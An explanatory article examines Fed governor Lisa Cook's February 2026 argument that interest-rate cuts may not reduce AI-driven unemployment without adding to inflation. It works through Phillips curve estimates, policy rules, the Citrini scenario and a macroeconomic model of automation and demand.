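# Lisa Cook's February 2026 argument that rate cuts may not counter AI-driven unemployment

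## What did Lisa Cook say in February 2026?

On February 24, 2026, Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told a conference of business economists in Washington that artificial intelligence might cause unemployment that the Fed could not reduce without adding to inflation. Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, reasoned that AI can make the economy more productive while costing some people their jobs. Output would keep growing, and there might be no shortage of spending for the Fed to make up. Education, workforce programs and other policies outside the Fed might then address the problem better than monetary policy. Cook made this argument in five sentences of a short speech and hedged most of them, but it made headlines because the Fed usually responds to rising unemployment by cutting interest rates.

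### The Fed's goals and the terms of the argument

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States and consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) makes decisions on interest rates. According to the Fed, the committee's 12 voting members are the seven governors and five of the Reserve Bank presidents. As a governor, Cook has a permanent vote.

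The FOMC's main tool is the policy rate, or federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow reserves overnight. According to *Monetary Policy*, the Federal Reserve's introduction for the public, cutting this rate makes mortgages, consumer loans and business credit cheaper, so households and firms spend more. Economists call total spending on goods and services aggregate demand. A policy that works by raising or lowering it is a demand-side policy, a phrase Cook used.

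Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, known as the dual mandate. The FOMC defines stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year but sets no numerical target for employment. The St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026) explains that the committee defines maximum employment as the highest level the economy can sustain with stable prices, and holds that this level changes over time largely for reasons other than monetary policy. Technological change is one of those reasons.

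Slack means workers and capacity left idle because there is too little spending. This kind of unemployment is cyclical. For example, a restaurant lets a waiter go because customers are staying home, and the job comes back when they do. Structural unemployment persists even when spending is adequate, because the people out of work do not match the jobs on offer. A bookkeeper whose employer has switched to software may be out of work in a town full of vacancies for nurses and electricians. More spending there would mostly add to those vacancies.

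The natural rate of unemployment, u*, is the rate at which inflation tends neither to rise nor to fall. The gap between actual unemployment and u* is a rough gauge of slack, and in February 2026 it looked small. A week before Cook's speech, another governor, Barr (2026), said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that unemployment was broadly in line with many estimates of its long-run level. The neutral rate, r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Economists can't observe u* or r* directly, so they have to estimate both.

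### The speaker and the occasion

Cook studied the economics of innovation for two decades before she joined the Board in May 2022, and she used machine learning in her own research. President Trump tried to dismiss her over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026 and ruled 5–4 on June 29 that he could not fire her while she contests the allegations, according to Mueller (2026), *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*.

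Cook spoke at a conference held by the National Association for Business Economics (NABE), a professional body for economists who work largely outside universities. The conference, held on February 22–24, focused on AI, demographic change and geoeconomic tension, and its listed speakers included Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In a survey of 152 members by NABE (2026), which closed two weeks before the speech, members' concerns included AI, the deficit, housing and immigration. Curran (2026) wrote in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* that a report on AI's economic risks by a small firm, Citrini Research, had shaken the stock market the day before the speech.

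The FOMC cut the policy rate three times in a row at the end of 2025, then held it steady in January. Cook (2026) supported that hold in *Economic Outlook*, a speech given in Miami on February 4. Inflation over the year to December was an estimated 2.9 percent, well above the target, and she judged the risks to be tilted toward higher inflation. So even before considering AI, she had to weigh how much a further cut would raise inflation.

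### The argument, in order

Cook began with the case for optimism, saying that AI can raise productivity growth by speeding up the creation of ideas. She drew on the economist Paul Romer, whose theory of growth centers on ideas and stresses that many people can use the same idea without using it up. If AI gives non-experts powerful analytical tools, more of them can become inventors and entrepreneurs, and their ideas will lead to further ideas. She also expected new occupations, many of them impossible to imagine today, and noted that 60 percent of present occupations did not exist in 1940. Her examples included airplane designer and cybersecurity analyst.

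Cook then turned to the costs of AI, which she said looked like the latest case of what Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, in which new products and methods replace old ones and the firms and jobs that depended on them. The economy, she said, appeared to be approaching "the most significant reorganization of work in generations." New jobs might arrive later than the losses, and in the meantime the unemployment rate could rise and the share of people working or looking for work could fall. Her argument requires only this delay, not a lasting net loss of jobs. Cook said she believed AI would ultimately change the economy and people's lives for the better.

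Cook saw early signs of AI's effect on jobs in weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent college graduates, at a time when some employers were giving entry-level tasks to AI. But overall unemployment was 4.3 percent, which she called low, and layoffs were subdued. She thought it was too soon to see effects in the economy as a whole. Her remarks on monetary policy were therefore about something that might happen, and she presented it as an issue she was studying.

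She raised two such issues. One was the neutral rate, which she thought AI investment might be pushing up for now and which might fall later. The other was unemployment, and her reasoning there runs as follows:

1. AI continues to raise productivity, and economic growth stays strong.
2. At the same time, churn in the labor market pushes unemployment up.
3. In a boom of this kind, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack."
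4. The Fed's normal monetary policy works on the demand side. (Cook did not argue for this; she took it as given.)
5. Therefore that policy "may not be able to ameliorate an AI-caused unemployment spell" unless the Fed accepts more inflationary pressure.

Cook concluded that policymakers would face a tradeoff between unemployment and inflation. She said monetary policy would still have a role, but education, workforce and other nonmonetary policies might be better suited to addressing AI-driven unemployment because they can be more targeted. For example, a training program can target the people who lost their jobs, while a change in the policy rate affects the whole economy.

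Premises 1 and 2 can both be true, even though strong growth usually goes with falling unemployment. Output growth is roughly growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour. If output grows by 3 percent in a year and output per hour grows by 4 percent, hours worked fall by about 1 percent despite the strong growth in output.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Cook did little to support. If unemployment rises from 4.3 to 5.5 percent (a hypothetical figure) while the natural rate, u*, stays at about 4.3, there are 1.2 percentage points of slack, and the textbook response is a rate cut. But if the displaced workers are a poor match for the open jobs, u* may also have risen to 5.5. Then there is no slack, and extra spending would mostly raise wages and prices. The FOMC cannot tell from strong growth which case it faces, because spending can grow fast and still fall short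 of what a more productive economy can produce. Cook allowed for both cases by saying "may not."

Cook's conclusion also leaves open that a rate cut could lower unemployment for a time. Her point was that it might do so only while raising inflation, and after nearly five years of above-target inflation, she was not inclined to treat that increase as minor.

In a panel discussion after the speech, Cook said that productivity figures for the whole economy might not show AI's effect for another five to 10 years, according to Curran. This complicates her argument, whose first premise is a productivity boom. If the statistics lag by years, the FOMC could have to decide whether a rise in unemployment reflects slack before the data show the boom that would explain it. Cook added that the Fed already builds AI into its forecasts, citing AI's possible effects on the neutral rate and the contribution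 of data-center investment to growth. Both examples relate more to her second issue than to her first.

### Her words and the reporters' words

People who know the argument from the news have probably seen a slightly stronger version than the one the Fed published. The Fed's text does not contain the phrase "rate cuts" or the word "structural." Reporters added both ideas. Reuters reported in *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* that the Fed might be unable to counter the rise "with lower interest rates," and described unemployment as going up "on a structural basis."

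The first interpretation is safe, because normal demand-side monetary policy responds to unemployment with a lower policy rate. The second is reasonable but goes further than Cook did. Unemployment without slack is close to what economists mean by structural unemployment, but she named no particular mismatch of skills or places. She spoke of churn, and of job losses that come before job gains. That delay could end within a few years, or the unemployment could become lasting if people's skills lose their value while they wait.

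Reuters also stated Cook's point more firmly than she did, writing that the Fed "would not be able to react" without risking higher inflation, where Cook had said "may not." More consequentially, when Reuters quoted her on education and workforce policy, it used an ellipsis to cut the start of the sentence, where she said that "there is a role for monetary policy." A reader of the wire story could easily and wrongly conclude that Cook saw no role for the Fed.

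The Bloomberg headline over Curran's story kept "may not" but left out the inflation condition, so Cook's warning that rate cuts might not reduce AI-driven unemployment without raising inflation reads like a warning that they might not work at all. The story itself quoted the condition. *Fed’s Cook Says AI Productivity Boom May Call for Broader Policy Toolkit*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, attributes to Cook a quotation ending in "structural change" that appears nowhere in the Fed's text. It is almost certainly a paraphrase, since it closely follows her passage. The Fed's text is the one to quote, though the cover of the PDF misprints the year as 2025.

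### Where the argument came from

Cook had made most parts of this argument before the February 2026 speech. In September 2023, she told a conference in Toronto that the effect on monetary policy would depend on whether AI was "just another app or something more profound," according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Cook Sees Signs AI Could Improve US Labor Productivity* (2023). The idea that someone other than the Fed should look after displaced workers dates to at least March 2024, when investingLive's *Fed's Cook Q&A* (2024) summarized her as saying that it would fall to Congress, as the fiscal authority, to address AI's impact on workers and wages.

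Cook (2024) gave her fullest account of displacement that September in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for America's Workers?*, a talk at Ohio State University. She proposed three questions to ask about any job: how many of its tasks AI can perform well enough, whether AI complements the worker or substitutes for them, and how strongly demand for the product responds when its price falls. She illustrated the third with programming. If AI halves the hours that a software project takes, and the price halves too, customers must order more than twice as many projects before programmers work more hours in total. Economists call this a price elasticity of demand greater than one. Cook left open whether demand for software would be that elastic, but by February 2026 coders were her leading example of falling demand for labor.

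In the Ohio State speech, Cook also discussed retraining, both inside firms and for workers who would have to change occupation, and compared it to efforts for manufacturing workers over the previous 50 years. She did not link displacement to the limits of interest-rate policy. Five days later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Path Ahead for Productivity*, Cook (2024) came somewhat closer to making that link when she told a conference in Atlanta that labor-market adjustments to new technology "can affect maximum employment." But she presented productivity gains mainly as good news for the Fed. She hoped they would serve as "a counterweight to inflation" and expected them to arrive with "long and variable lags."

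In *AI*, a July 2025 speech to researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Cook (2025) said that AI could change the Fed's notion of maximum employment or its estimate of the natural rate of unemployment (u*). This restates premise 3, since a rise in unemployment adds no slack if u* rises by the same amount. She did not spell out what would follow for the policy rate. She said that a successful response to the disruption would be of paramount importance but "lies outside the mandate of monetary policy."

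Cook made nearly all the rest of the argument in her Miami speech of February 4, 2026. She warned that "job destruction may precede job creation," with higher unemployment as the economy adjusts. She also worried that the costs of AI investment could arrive before the productivity gains that would hold inflation down. She used the reasoning about slack too, but applied it to consumer sentiment rather than AI-driven unemployment. Sentiment was weaker than one would expect in a solid economy, and she attributed this to four causes, including uncertainty about AI and jobs. She said these causes were real but did not point to slack that the Fed could tackle with its "typical demand-side monetary policy."

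Twenty days later, on February 24 in Washington, Cook applied the same reasoning to unemployment itself. This was the main new point, and a large step. The Fed can discount a gloomy survey if the other data look sound, but unemployment is one of the main measures it uses to judge the employment half of its mandate. Cook was now saying that a rise in unemployment might, under some conditions, be a poor reason to stimulate demand. She also named the consequence, a tradeoff between unemployment and inflation, which she had not done in her earlier remarks on AI and jobs.

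Her view of the Fed's role also shifted. In July 2025 she had said that responding to AI's disruptions was outside the mandate of monetary policy. In February 2026 she gave monetary policy a role but doubted how much it could achieve without raising inflation. How much it can achieve depends on how a cut in the policy rate creates jobs.

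## How do rate cuts reduce unemployment, and why might they fail against AI?

A rate cut creates jobs indirectly, by making credit cheaper so that households and firms spend more. Federal Reserve Education's *Teaching the New Tools of Monetary Policy* explains that firms that sell more then produce more, and are likely to hire workers to do so. Those workers spend their wages, which gives other firms a reason to expand, and unemployment falls.

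Suppose a rate cut leads a family to borrow for a new kitchen, and the contractor needs another electrician. In a slump, some electricians are out of work, and one takes the job at the going wage. The extra spending creates a job with little effect on prices. Once those electricians are back at work, the next contractor has to hire one away from a competitor by offering higher pay. Wages rise, the contractor charges more for kitchens, and further spending mostly raises prices. Across the economy, this starts to happen when unemployment falls to roughly u*.

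### Where the chain breaks

Now suppose the person out of work is the bookkeeper who lost her job to software. She cannot wire a kitchen, and in most of the United States she would need a license that takes years to earn. Even with the right skills, she may live hundreds of miles from the building boom, with a house to sell and a husband who has a job. Contractors start bidding up electricians' wages while she is still unemployed, so wage pressure begins at a higher unemployment rate than before, which means u* has risen.

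The rise in unemployment may be temporary. In Barr's more gradual scenario, a skills mismatch raises unemployment somewhat until people's education and training choices catch up. He also noted that AI might change some parts of the labor market structurally but not others, so an increase in unemployment could easily be part structural and part cyclical.

AI could also break the chain earlier, between spending and hiring. If cheaper credit brings an accounting firm more clients and software does the extra work, output rises but employment does not. This differs from the problem Cook described, because a firm that can serve more clients at almost no extra cost has little reason to raise wages or prices. A rate cut would cause inflation only if the extra spending ran into a shortage, for example of electricians, nurses or the electric power that data centers use.

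### The cost in inflation

The Phillips curve puts numbers on this. It relates inflation to the gap between unemployment and its natural rate, and a simple version is:

inflation = last year's inflation − 0.3 × (u − u*)

The slope, 0.3, is illustrative. It means that each percentage point of unemployment above u* lowers inflation by 0.3 points a year, and each point below u* raises it by the same amount. The equation includes last year's inflation because this version assumes that people expect it to continue and set wages and prices accordingly. Economists call this version accelerationist because inflation keeps rising as long as unemployment stays below u*.

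Suppose unemployment rises from 4.3 to 6.3 percent while inflation is at the Fed's 2 percent target. If u* is still 4.3 percent, the economy has 2 percentage points of slack, and without Fed action inflation would fall to 1.4 percent after one year and 0.8 percent after two. A rate cut that brings unemployment back to 4.3 percent is right because it serves both of the Fed's goals.

But if AI has raised u* to 5.8 percent, 1.5 points of the increase are structural and only 0.5 points are slack. A modest rate cut that brings unemployment down to 5.8 percent still wouldn't raise inflation. Forcing unemployment back to 4.3 percent would put it 1.5 points below u* and add 0.45 points to inflation every year, taking it to 2.45 percent, then 2.9, then 3.35. On this version of the curve, the FOMC could then get inflation back to 2 percent only by keeping unemployment above u*, for example at 7.3 percent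 for three years, so the earlier reduction in unemployment would be offset by higher unemployment later.

The FOMC would find the two cases hard to tell apart at first. If it took no action, inflation after one year would be 1.4 percent in the first case and 1.85 percent in the second, and a jump in energy prices could hide that difference.

The cost looks much smaller if people trust the Fed to keep inflation near 2 percent. Economists then describe inflation expectations as anchored, and the curve becomes:

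inflation = 2 − 0.3 × (u − u*)

Holding unemployment at 4.3 percent now raises inflation to 2.45 percent, where it stays. If the Fed later lets unemployment return to 5.8 percent, inflation falls back to 2 percent without unemployment having to rise above that level. In exchange for 0.45 points of extra inflation, about 2.5 million more people would have jobs, given a US labor force of roughly 170 million. A policymaker could reasonably accept that trade, so how strong Cook's warning is depends heavily on which version is closer to the truth.

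Good evidence supports the anchored version. Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, attribute most of the stability of US inflation since the 1990s to firmer long-run inflation expectations. But their version of the curve covers only temporary movements in unemployment. If the public believed that the Fed would hold unemployment below u* indefinitely, long-run expectations would rise, and in their model inflation rises one for one with those expectations.

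Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025), in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, are more pessimistic and conclude that the expectations of most people and firms were never anchored and still are not. Lansing (2026), in *Demand versus Supply*, reports that survey measures of how well short-run expectations are anchored have declined modestly since early 2020. The anchored equation is probably a fair guide to a year or two of low unemployment, but it is a poor guide to a longer attempt to keep unemployment low, especially one that starts after years of above-target inflation.

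### How flat is the curve?

Cook's tradeoff depends on the slope of the Phillips curve as much as on expectations. Hazell and colleagues reproduce James Stock and Mark Watson's estimates, in which the slope of the accelerationist curve falls from 0.67 in 1960–1983 to 0.03 in 2000–2019. If 0.03 were right, holding unemployment 1.5 points below u* would add less than 0.05 points a year to inflation, and the tradeoff would hardly exist.

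That figure is almost certainly too low. Furlanetto and Lepetit (2024), in a survey also titled *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, explain that a good central bank makes the slope hard to measure. It cuts rates when demand weakens and raises them when demand surges, which removes the movements in inflation that would reveal the slope. The data then mostly reflect supply shocks, which tend to push inflation and unemployment up together.

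The older figure is probably too high. In the early 1980s, unemployment rose just as the public came to believe that the Fed, under Paul Volcker, would bring inflation down. This change in beliefs made the curve look steeper than it was. Jørgensen and Lansing (2024) accounted for changes in how well inflation expectations were anchored and found a stable underlying slope from 1960 to 2019 in *Anchored Inflation Expectations and the Slope of the Phillips Curve*.

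Hazell and colleagues got around both problems by comparing US states. The Fed sets one policy rate for the whole country, and beliefs about its long-run target are also national, so neither can explain why inflation differs between Texas and Illinois in the same quarter. The researchers measured how inflation in locally produced services, such as restaurant meals, varies with a state's unemployment, and estimated the effect on rents separately. Their figures imply a national slope of:

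4 × (0.58 × 0.0062 + 0.42 × 0.0243) × 6.16 ≈ 0.34

The two small numbers are the estimated slopes for non-housing prices and rents, and 0.58 and 0.42 are those categories' weights in core consumer prices. The 4 converts quarterly inflation to annual. The 6.16 reflects the persistence of unemployment. When unemployment is high today, it will probably be high next year too, and firms take that into account when they set prices.

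Furlanetto and Lepetit list seven recent estimates of the slope. For the latest period each study covers, four are between 0.24 and 0.33 (ignoring the minus sign), the highest is 0.38, and the lowest is zero. The list also includes a figure of 0.055 from Hazell and colleagues, which is low because it leaves out the adjustment for persistence. Multiplying it by 6.16 to make that adjustment gives the same 0.34. The table shows what different slopes would mean for the example.

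| Slope | Source | Effect on inflation of holding unemployment 1.5 points below u* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Accelerationist curve, 1960–1983 (Hazell and colleagues) | +1.0 point every year |
| 0.03 | Accelerationist curve, 2000–2019 (Hazell and colleagues) | +0.05 points every year |
| 0.38 | Highest recent estimate (Furlanetto and Lepetit) | +0.6 points in total, with expectations anchored |
| 0.34 | Comparison of states (Hazell and colleagues) | +0.5 points in total, with expectations anchored |
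| 0 | Lowest recent estimate (Furlanetto and Lepetit) | None |

These estimates are not strictly comparable, because the studies measure inflation, unemployment and expectations differently. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, concludes that economists have settled the sign of the slope and its rough size in recent decades, but that no method yet gives a national figure precise enough for a policy calculation. A slope of 0.3 is therefore a sensible working number, but the true effect on inflation could be well above or below 0.45 points.

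The curve may also be steeper when workers are scarce, and unemployment of 4.3 percent with u* at 5.8 is by definition a tight labor market. Furlanetto and Lepetit cite a study of metropolitan areas in which Andrea Cerrato and Giulia Gitti found that the slope tripled between the years before the pandemic and the period from March 2021 to August 2022. Tripling the 0.3 in the example would raise the added inflation from 0.45 to 1.35 points. But *The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks in Driving Inflation* (Beaudry, Hou and Portier, 2025) finds that a nearly flat curve still fits US data after 2020, once it accounts for the way supply shocks raised people's short-term expectations of inflation. According to Vansteenberghe, much of this disagreement is about whether the equation should use the expectations of experts or those of households and firms. If the curve is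 nearly flat, low unemployment itself adds little inflation, but expectations can still move quickly when something else goes wrong.

### What a standard policy rule prescribes

Policymakers regularly consult simple formulas that turn inflation and unemployment into a policy rate, although the FOMC does not bind itself to any of them. One of those in the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) is the "balanced approach" rule:

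policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2 × (u* − u)

If the neutral rate, r*, is 1 percent, inflation is 2 percent, and u and u* are both 4.3 percent before the shock, the rule gives a policy rate of 3 percent. Unemployment then rises to 6.3 percent. If u* is still 4.3 percent, the last term is −4 and the rule gives −1 percent. The Fed cannot cut that far because of the zero lower bound, which limits further cuts when rates are near zero. If u* has risen to 5.8 percent, the last term is −1 and the rule gives 2 percent.

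At the same inflation and unemployment rates, the prescribed cut can be 4 percentage points or 1 percentage point, depending on the estimate of u*. Each 0.1-point change in that estimate moves the prescribed rate by 0.2 points.

Even in the second case, the rule calls for a cut, because half a point of the rise in unemployment is slack. Cook's reasoning would support a smaller cut if u* had risen less than unemployment, and no cut only if it had risen as much.

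Other rules reduce the problem but don't solve it. The best-known, the Taylor rule of 1993, gives the unemployment gap half as much weight and prescribes a policy rate of 1 percent in the first case and 2.5 percent in the second. A third, the first-difference rule, avoids u* by using the change in unemployment over the past year. If unemployment is 2 points higher than a year earlier and inflation is on target, this rule prescribes cutting the policy rate by 2 points from the previous quarter, whether or not there is any slack. This protects against bad estimates of u*, but it also assumes away the possibility Cook raised, that unemployment could rise without creating slack.

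### What the productivity boom does to inflation

The example so far includes a rise in u* but leaves out Cook's first premise, a productivity boom. That premise is the weakest part of her argument because a productivity boom by itself lowers inflation.

Prices depend on labor cost per unit of output, which grows at roughly the rate of wage growth minus productivity growth. If wages grow by 3.5 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, unit labor costs grow by 2 percent. If AI raises productivity growth to 3 percent and wage growth stays the same, unit labor costs grow by only 0.5 percent. If firms pass on a third of that 1.5-percentage-point saving to customers, inflation is 0.5 percentage points lower than it would have been.

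There is good evidence that costs feed through to prices. In *Anatomy of the Phillips Curve*, Gagliardone, Gertler and colleagues (2025) used data on the prices, costs and output of individual Belgian manufacturers and found that inflation responds strongly to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. They argue that the curve looks flat when inflation is plotted against output because higher output raises marginal cost only a little, at least when inflation is moderate. In the model that Hazell and colleagues use, higher productivity lowers marginal cost and therefore inflation at any given rate of unemployment. In the speech in which he warned that monetary policy cannot fix structural unemployment, Barr similarly said that a lasting rise in productivity growth could let wages and activity grow faster without pushing up inflation.

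In the example, holding unemployment at 4.3 percent when u* is 5.8 percent adds 0.45 points to inflation. If productivity growth exceeds wage demands by enough to subtract 0.5 points, inflation falls from 2 percent to 1.95 percent, and the Fed can reverse the whole rise in unemployment without raising inflation. For the time being, inflation holds steady at an unemployment rate of about 4.1 percent (5.8 − 0.5/0.3).

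The relief ends once wage growth catches up, at 5 percent in this example. Unit labor costs then grow by 2 percent a year again, and the 0.45-point effect returns. The Fed saw wages lag in this way during the boom of the late 1990s.

While the lag lasts, the balanced-approach rule also implies a larger cut. With unemployment at 6.3 percent, u* at 5.8 and inflation down to 1.5, it gives a policy rate of 1.25 percent rather than 2. This assumes that r* stays at 1, although AI may be changing r* too.

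AI could make the lag unusually long. Furlanetto and Lepetit cite research on robots by Henrique Basso and Omar Rachedi, which found that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining power and makes wages and prices less sensitive to unemployment. If AI does the same to office workers, wages would take longer to catch up with productivity and the Phillips curve would be flatter. Both would make rate cuts less inflationary. This extrapolates from factories to offices, but it is plausible because workers threatened by AI are in a weak position to demand a raise.

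Demand also has to keep up with supply. If capacity grows by 4 percent while spending grows by 3 percent, the resulting unemployment is slack, and a rate cut is a suitable response even if AI started the process. Displaced workers could widen the gap by spending less, and in some models AI lowers demand across the economy.

Investment in AI, by contrast, adds to demand. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve reported that productivity growth was strong and that capital investment had risen considerably in the first quarter, while household consumption had grown only very modestly. Inflation had also risen, but partly because of supply shocks, including one to energy. Demand seems to have roughly kept up with what the economy could produce, with a lot of help from investment. If that investment slowed before consumption picked up, slack could appear quickly.

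### When Cook's inference is valid

Suppose the productivity boom lowers inflation by s points a year and the Phillips curve has slope b. The Fed can then bring unemployment down to u* − s/b without raising inflation. In the example, u* is 5.8 percent, b is 0.3 and s is 0.2, so the limit is about 5.1 percent. Rate cuts could therefore reverse about 1.2 points of the 2-point rise in unemployment without raising inflation, but reversing the remaining 0.8 points would raise it.

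Cook's inference, that the Fed can't undo the rise in unemployment without adding to inflation, therefore holds under these conditions:

1. Displacement raises u*, because the people who lose their jobs cannot fill the ones that extra spending creates, and the mismatch lasts longer than a rate cut takes to work.
2. The rise in u* is larger than s/b. In the example, where u* rises by 1.5 points, the boom must take less than 0.45 points a year off inflation.
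3. The slope b is clearly above zero. Whether the resulting inflation is serious then depends on how steep the curve is and how well expectations are anchored.

Cook's stronger suggestion, that the rise in unemployment may involve no added slack, holds only if demand also keeps pace with the economy's growing capacity. If demand falls behind, unemployment will be above the lowest level consistent with stable inflation, and a rate cut can bring it down to that level without raising inflation.

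These conditions can hold at the same time, so Cook's claim that monetary policy "may not" be able to help is sound as she worded it. But a productivity boom does not guarantee them, and the second is likely to fail early in a boom. Productivity is then furthest ahead of wages, so rate cuts carry the least inflation risk just when the first displaced workers need them. Later, wages catch up and productivity does less to hold down inflation, but by then some of those workers will have retrained or moved, and u* will have started to fall. Cook's tradeoff is most severe if wages adjust faster than the displaced workers do.

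## Could rate cuts help after all?

Rate cuts could help if AI raises unemployment by reducing spending. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and if their lost income goes to people who save more of it, total spending can fall even while AI makes the economy more productive. This unemployment is slack, which a rate cut can reduce without much inflation. Cook's warning applies when demand stays strong while unemployment rises.

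### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which shook the stock market the day before Cook spoke, is the best-known version of this story. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction."

Firms replace white-collar staff with AI agents. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The people it lays off were well paid, and the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, according to Citrini. A 2 percent fall in white-collar employment therefore cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent, after a few quarters in which people run down their savings. Firms that sell to consumers lose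 revenue and buy more AI to protect their margins, which leads to more layoffs. Later, some of the former professionals struggle to pay their mortgages, and banks tighten credit.

Shares in DoorDash, American Express and other companies named in the report fell 6 percent or more, according to Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini’s AI Scenario?*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction." Alap Shah, who co-wrote the report, confirmed that his hedge fund had bet against businesses it expected AI to disrupt.

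Citrini did not think rate cuts would solve the problem. In its scenario, they can calm financial markets, but an AI agent would still do the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. Citrini's conclusion is similar to Cook's, but its reasoning is weaker. A rate cut would not restore the product manager's job, but it could create other jobs by raising spending elsewhere. Citrini also describes an economy on the edge of a deflationary spiral, which would be a good time to cut rates because the Fed would not have to worry about inflation.

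### Would spending really fall?

Fed Governor Christopher Waller thought Citrini had exaggerated the job losses. "AI is a tool. It's not going to replace us as human beings," he said at a Boston Fed conference on the day of Cook's speech, according to Curran. He also said there that he was not a "doom and gloomer" about AI's economic impact, Derby reported for Reuters. But in October 2025, according to American Banker's *Waller: Policymakers 'must let the disruption occur' in AI*, he had said that AI was moving so fast that job losses would show up before the new jobs did, the same sequence Cook described.

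Several economists disputed the claim that job losses would weaken spending. A White House economist said Citrini's report "violates some of the basic accounting in economics," according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. In Citrini's own example, a company's combined bill for staff and AI falls from $105 million to $90 million. The $15 million it saves becomes profit or lower prices, and the $20 million it pays for AI is somebody's income. Citrini calls output that never circulates through the economy "Ghost GDP," but all output generates income for someone.

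Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objected that Citrini never asks what happens to demand once intelligence becomes much cheaper. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that Citrini's scenario requires labor income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend nothing.

Citadel's condition is too strict. Spending can fall if the owners of capital merely spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from workers who spend 85 cents of each dollar to shareholders who spend 35 cents. Consumption falls by $50 billion. Investment has to rise by that amount to fill the gap, and it may not. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, raised the same possibility in May, noting that workers helped by AI may only partly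 make up for the lost spending of those it displaces, especially if the workers it helps save more of what they earn.

Such a shift in income can last a long time without causing a slump. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause," the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British wages stagnated while output per person grew. The economy kept growing because demand came from sources other than rising wages.

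Other critics expected the Fed to make up any shortfall in demand. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy analyst Alex Armlovich, who wrote that if production grows while consumption stalls, "that's just a failure of monetary & fiscal policy," and that the Fed should quickly cut rates to zero. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), expected no shortage of demand, because AI would give people new things to buy and falling prices would make their money go further. He also thought the Fed would keep its influence, since people would want to invest the money it created.

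Armlovich and Cowen were responding to Citrini, but their argument is also relevant to Cook's. If the problem is weak spending, rate cuts are the right tool for it.

### A model of an AI slump

Two months later, Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf worked out the demand argument formally in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026). They divide the economy into workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who own all the capital and save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. Production consists of many tasks. Machines perform a share J of them, and progress in AI raises J. In the model, J is also the share of national income that goes to capital, so workers receive 1 − J.

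Total demand in the simplest version is:

demand = (1 − J) × Y + a × (J × Y / (r + δ))^ξ + I

Y is output, and the first term is workers' spending. The second is capitalists' spending, which depends on their wealth. That wealth equals capital's income, J × Y, divided by the sum of the real interest rate r and the rate δ at which capital wears out. The exponent ξ is 0.18, so when capitalists' wealth doubles, their spending rises by only 13 percent. The factor a falls as r rises, because higher rates encourage saving. The last term, I, is investment, which in this version only replaces worn-out capital.

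Output must equal demand. Setting the two equal and subtracting workers' spending from both sides leaves:

J × Y = a × (J × Y / (r + δ))^ξ + I

J now appears only as part of J × Y. If the central bank keeps r unchanged, J × Y cannot change, so any increase in J must reduce Y in proportion. In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, capital's share rises from 40 to 43 percent, so output must fall by 7 percent, to 0.40/0.43 of its old level. Their parameters also imply that employment falls by about 13 percent, because producing even the same amount takes fewer people. Letting investment vary does not prevent the fall in output. Firms want more machines because they can automate more, but fewer because they expect weaker sales, and the two effects cancel.

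Each firm that automates is acting sensibly, since it cuts its own costs, but it ignores the sales that other firms lose when its workers have less to spend. As in Citrini's loop, output falls, but here it settles at a lower level instead of continuing to fall.

If the central bank instead keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology raises output by 10 percent in the long run. Workers' share of output falls from 60 to 57 percent, but output grows enough to leave them about 4.5 percent better off. If the bank holds the real rate fixed, they end up about 12 percent worse off. This is the most direct challenge to Cook's argument, because here monetary policy determines whether AI causes a slump or a boom.

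However, the path to full employment in the example starts with a higher real rate. Firms invest heavily in automation at first, so the central bank has to raise the rate to keep the economy from overheating. Weak consumption requires a lower rate than before only after the investment boom fades. Fornaro and Wolf note that the rate would fall throughout if firms found it costly to change their investment quickly.

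Cook thought r* could follow a similar path, falling later if well-off consumers received a larger share of income. That is Fornaro and Wolf's mechanism, but she did not connect it to her warning about unemployment. If r* falls and the Fed leaves its policy rate unchanged, policy becomes tighter, and some of the resulting unemployment is slack.

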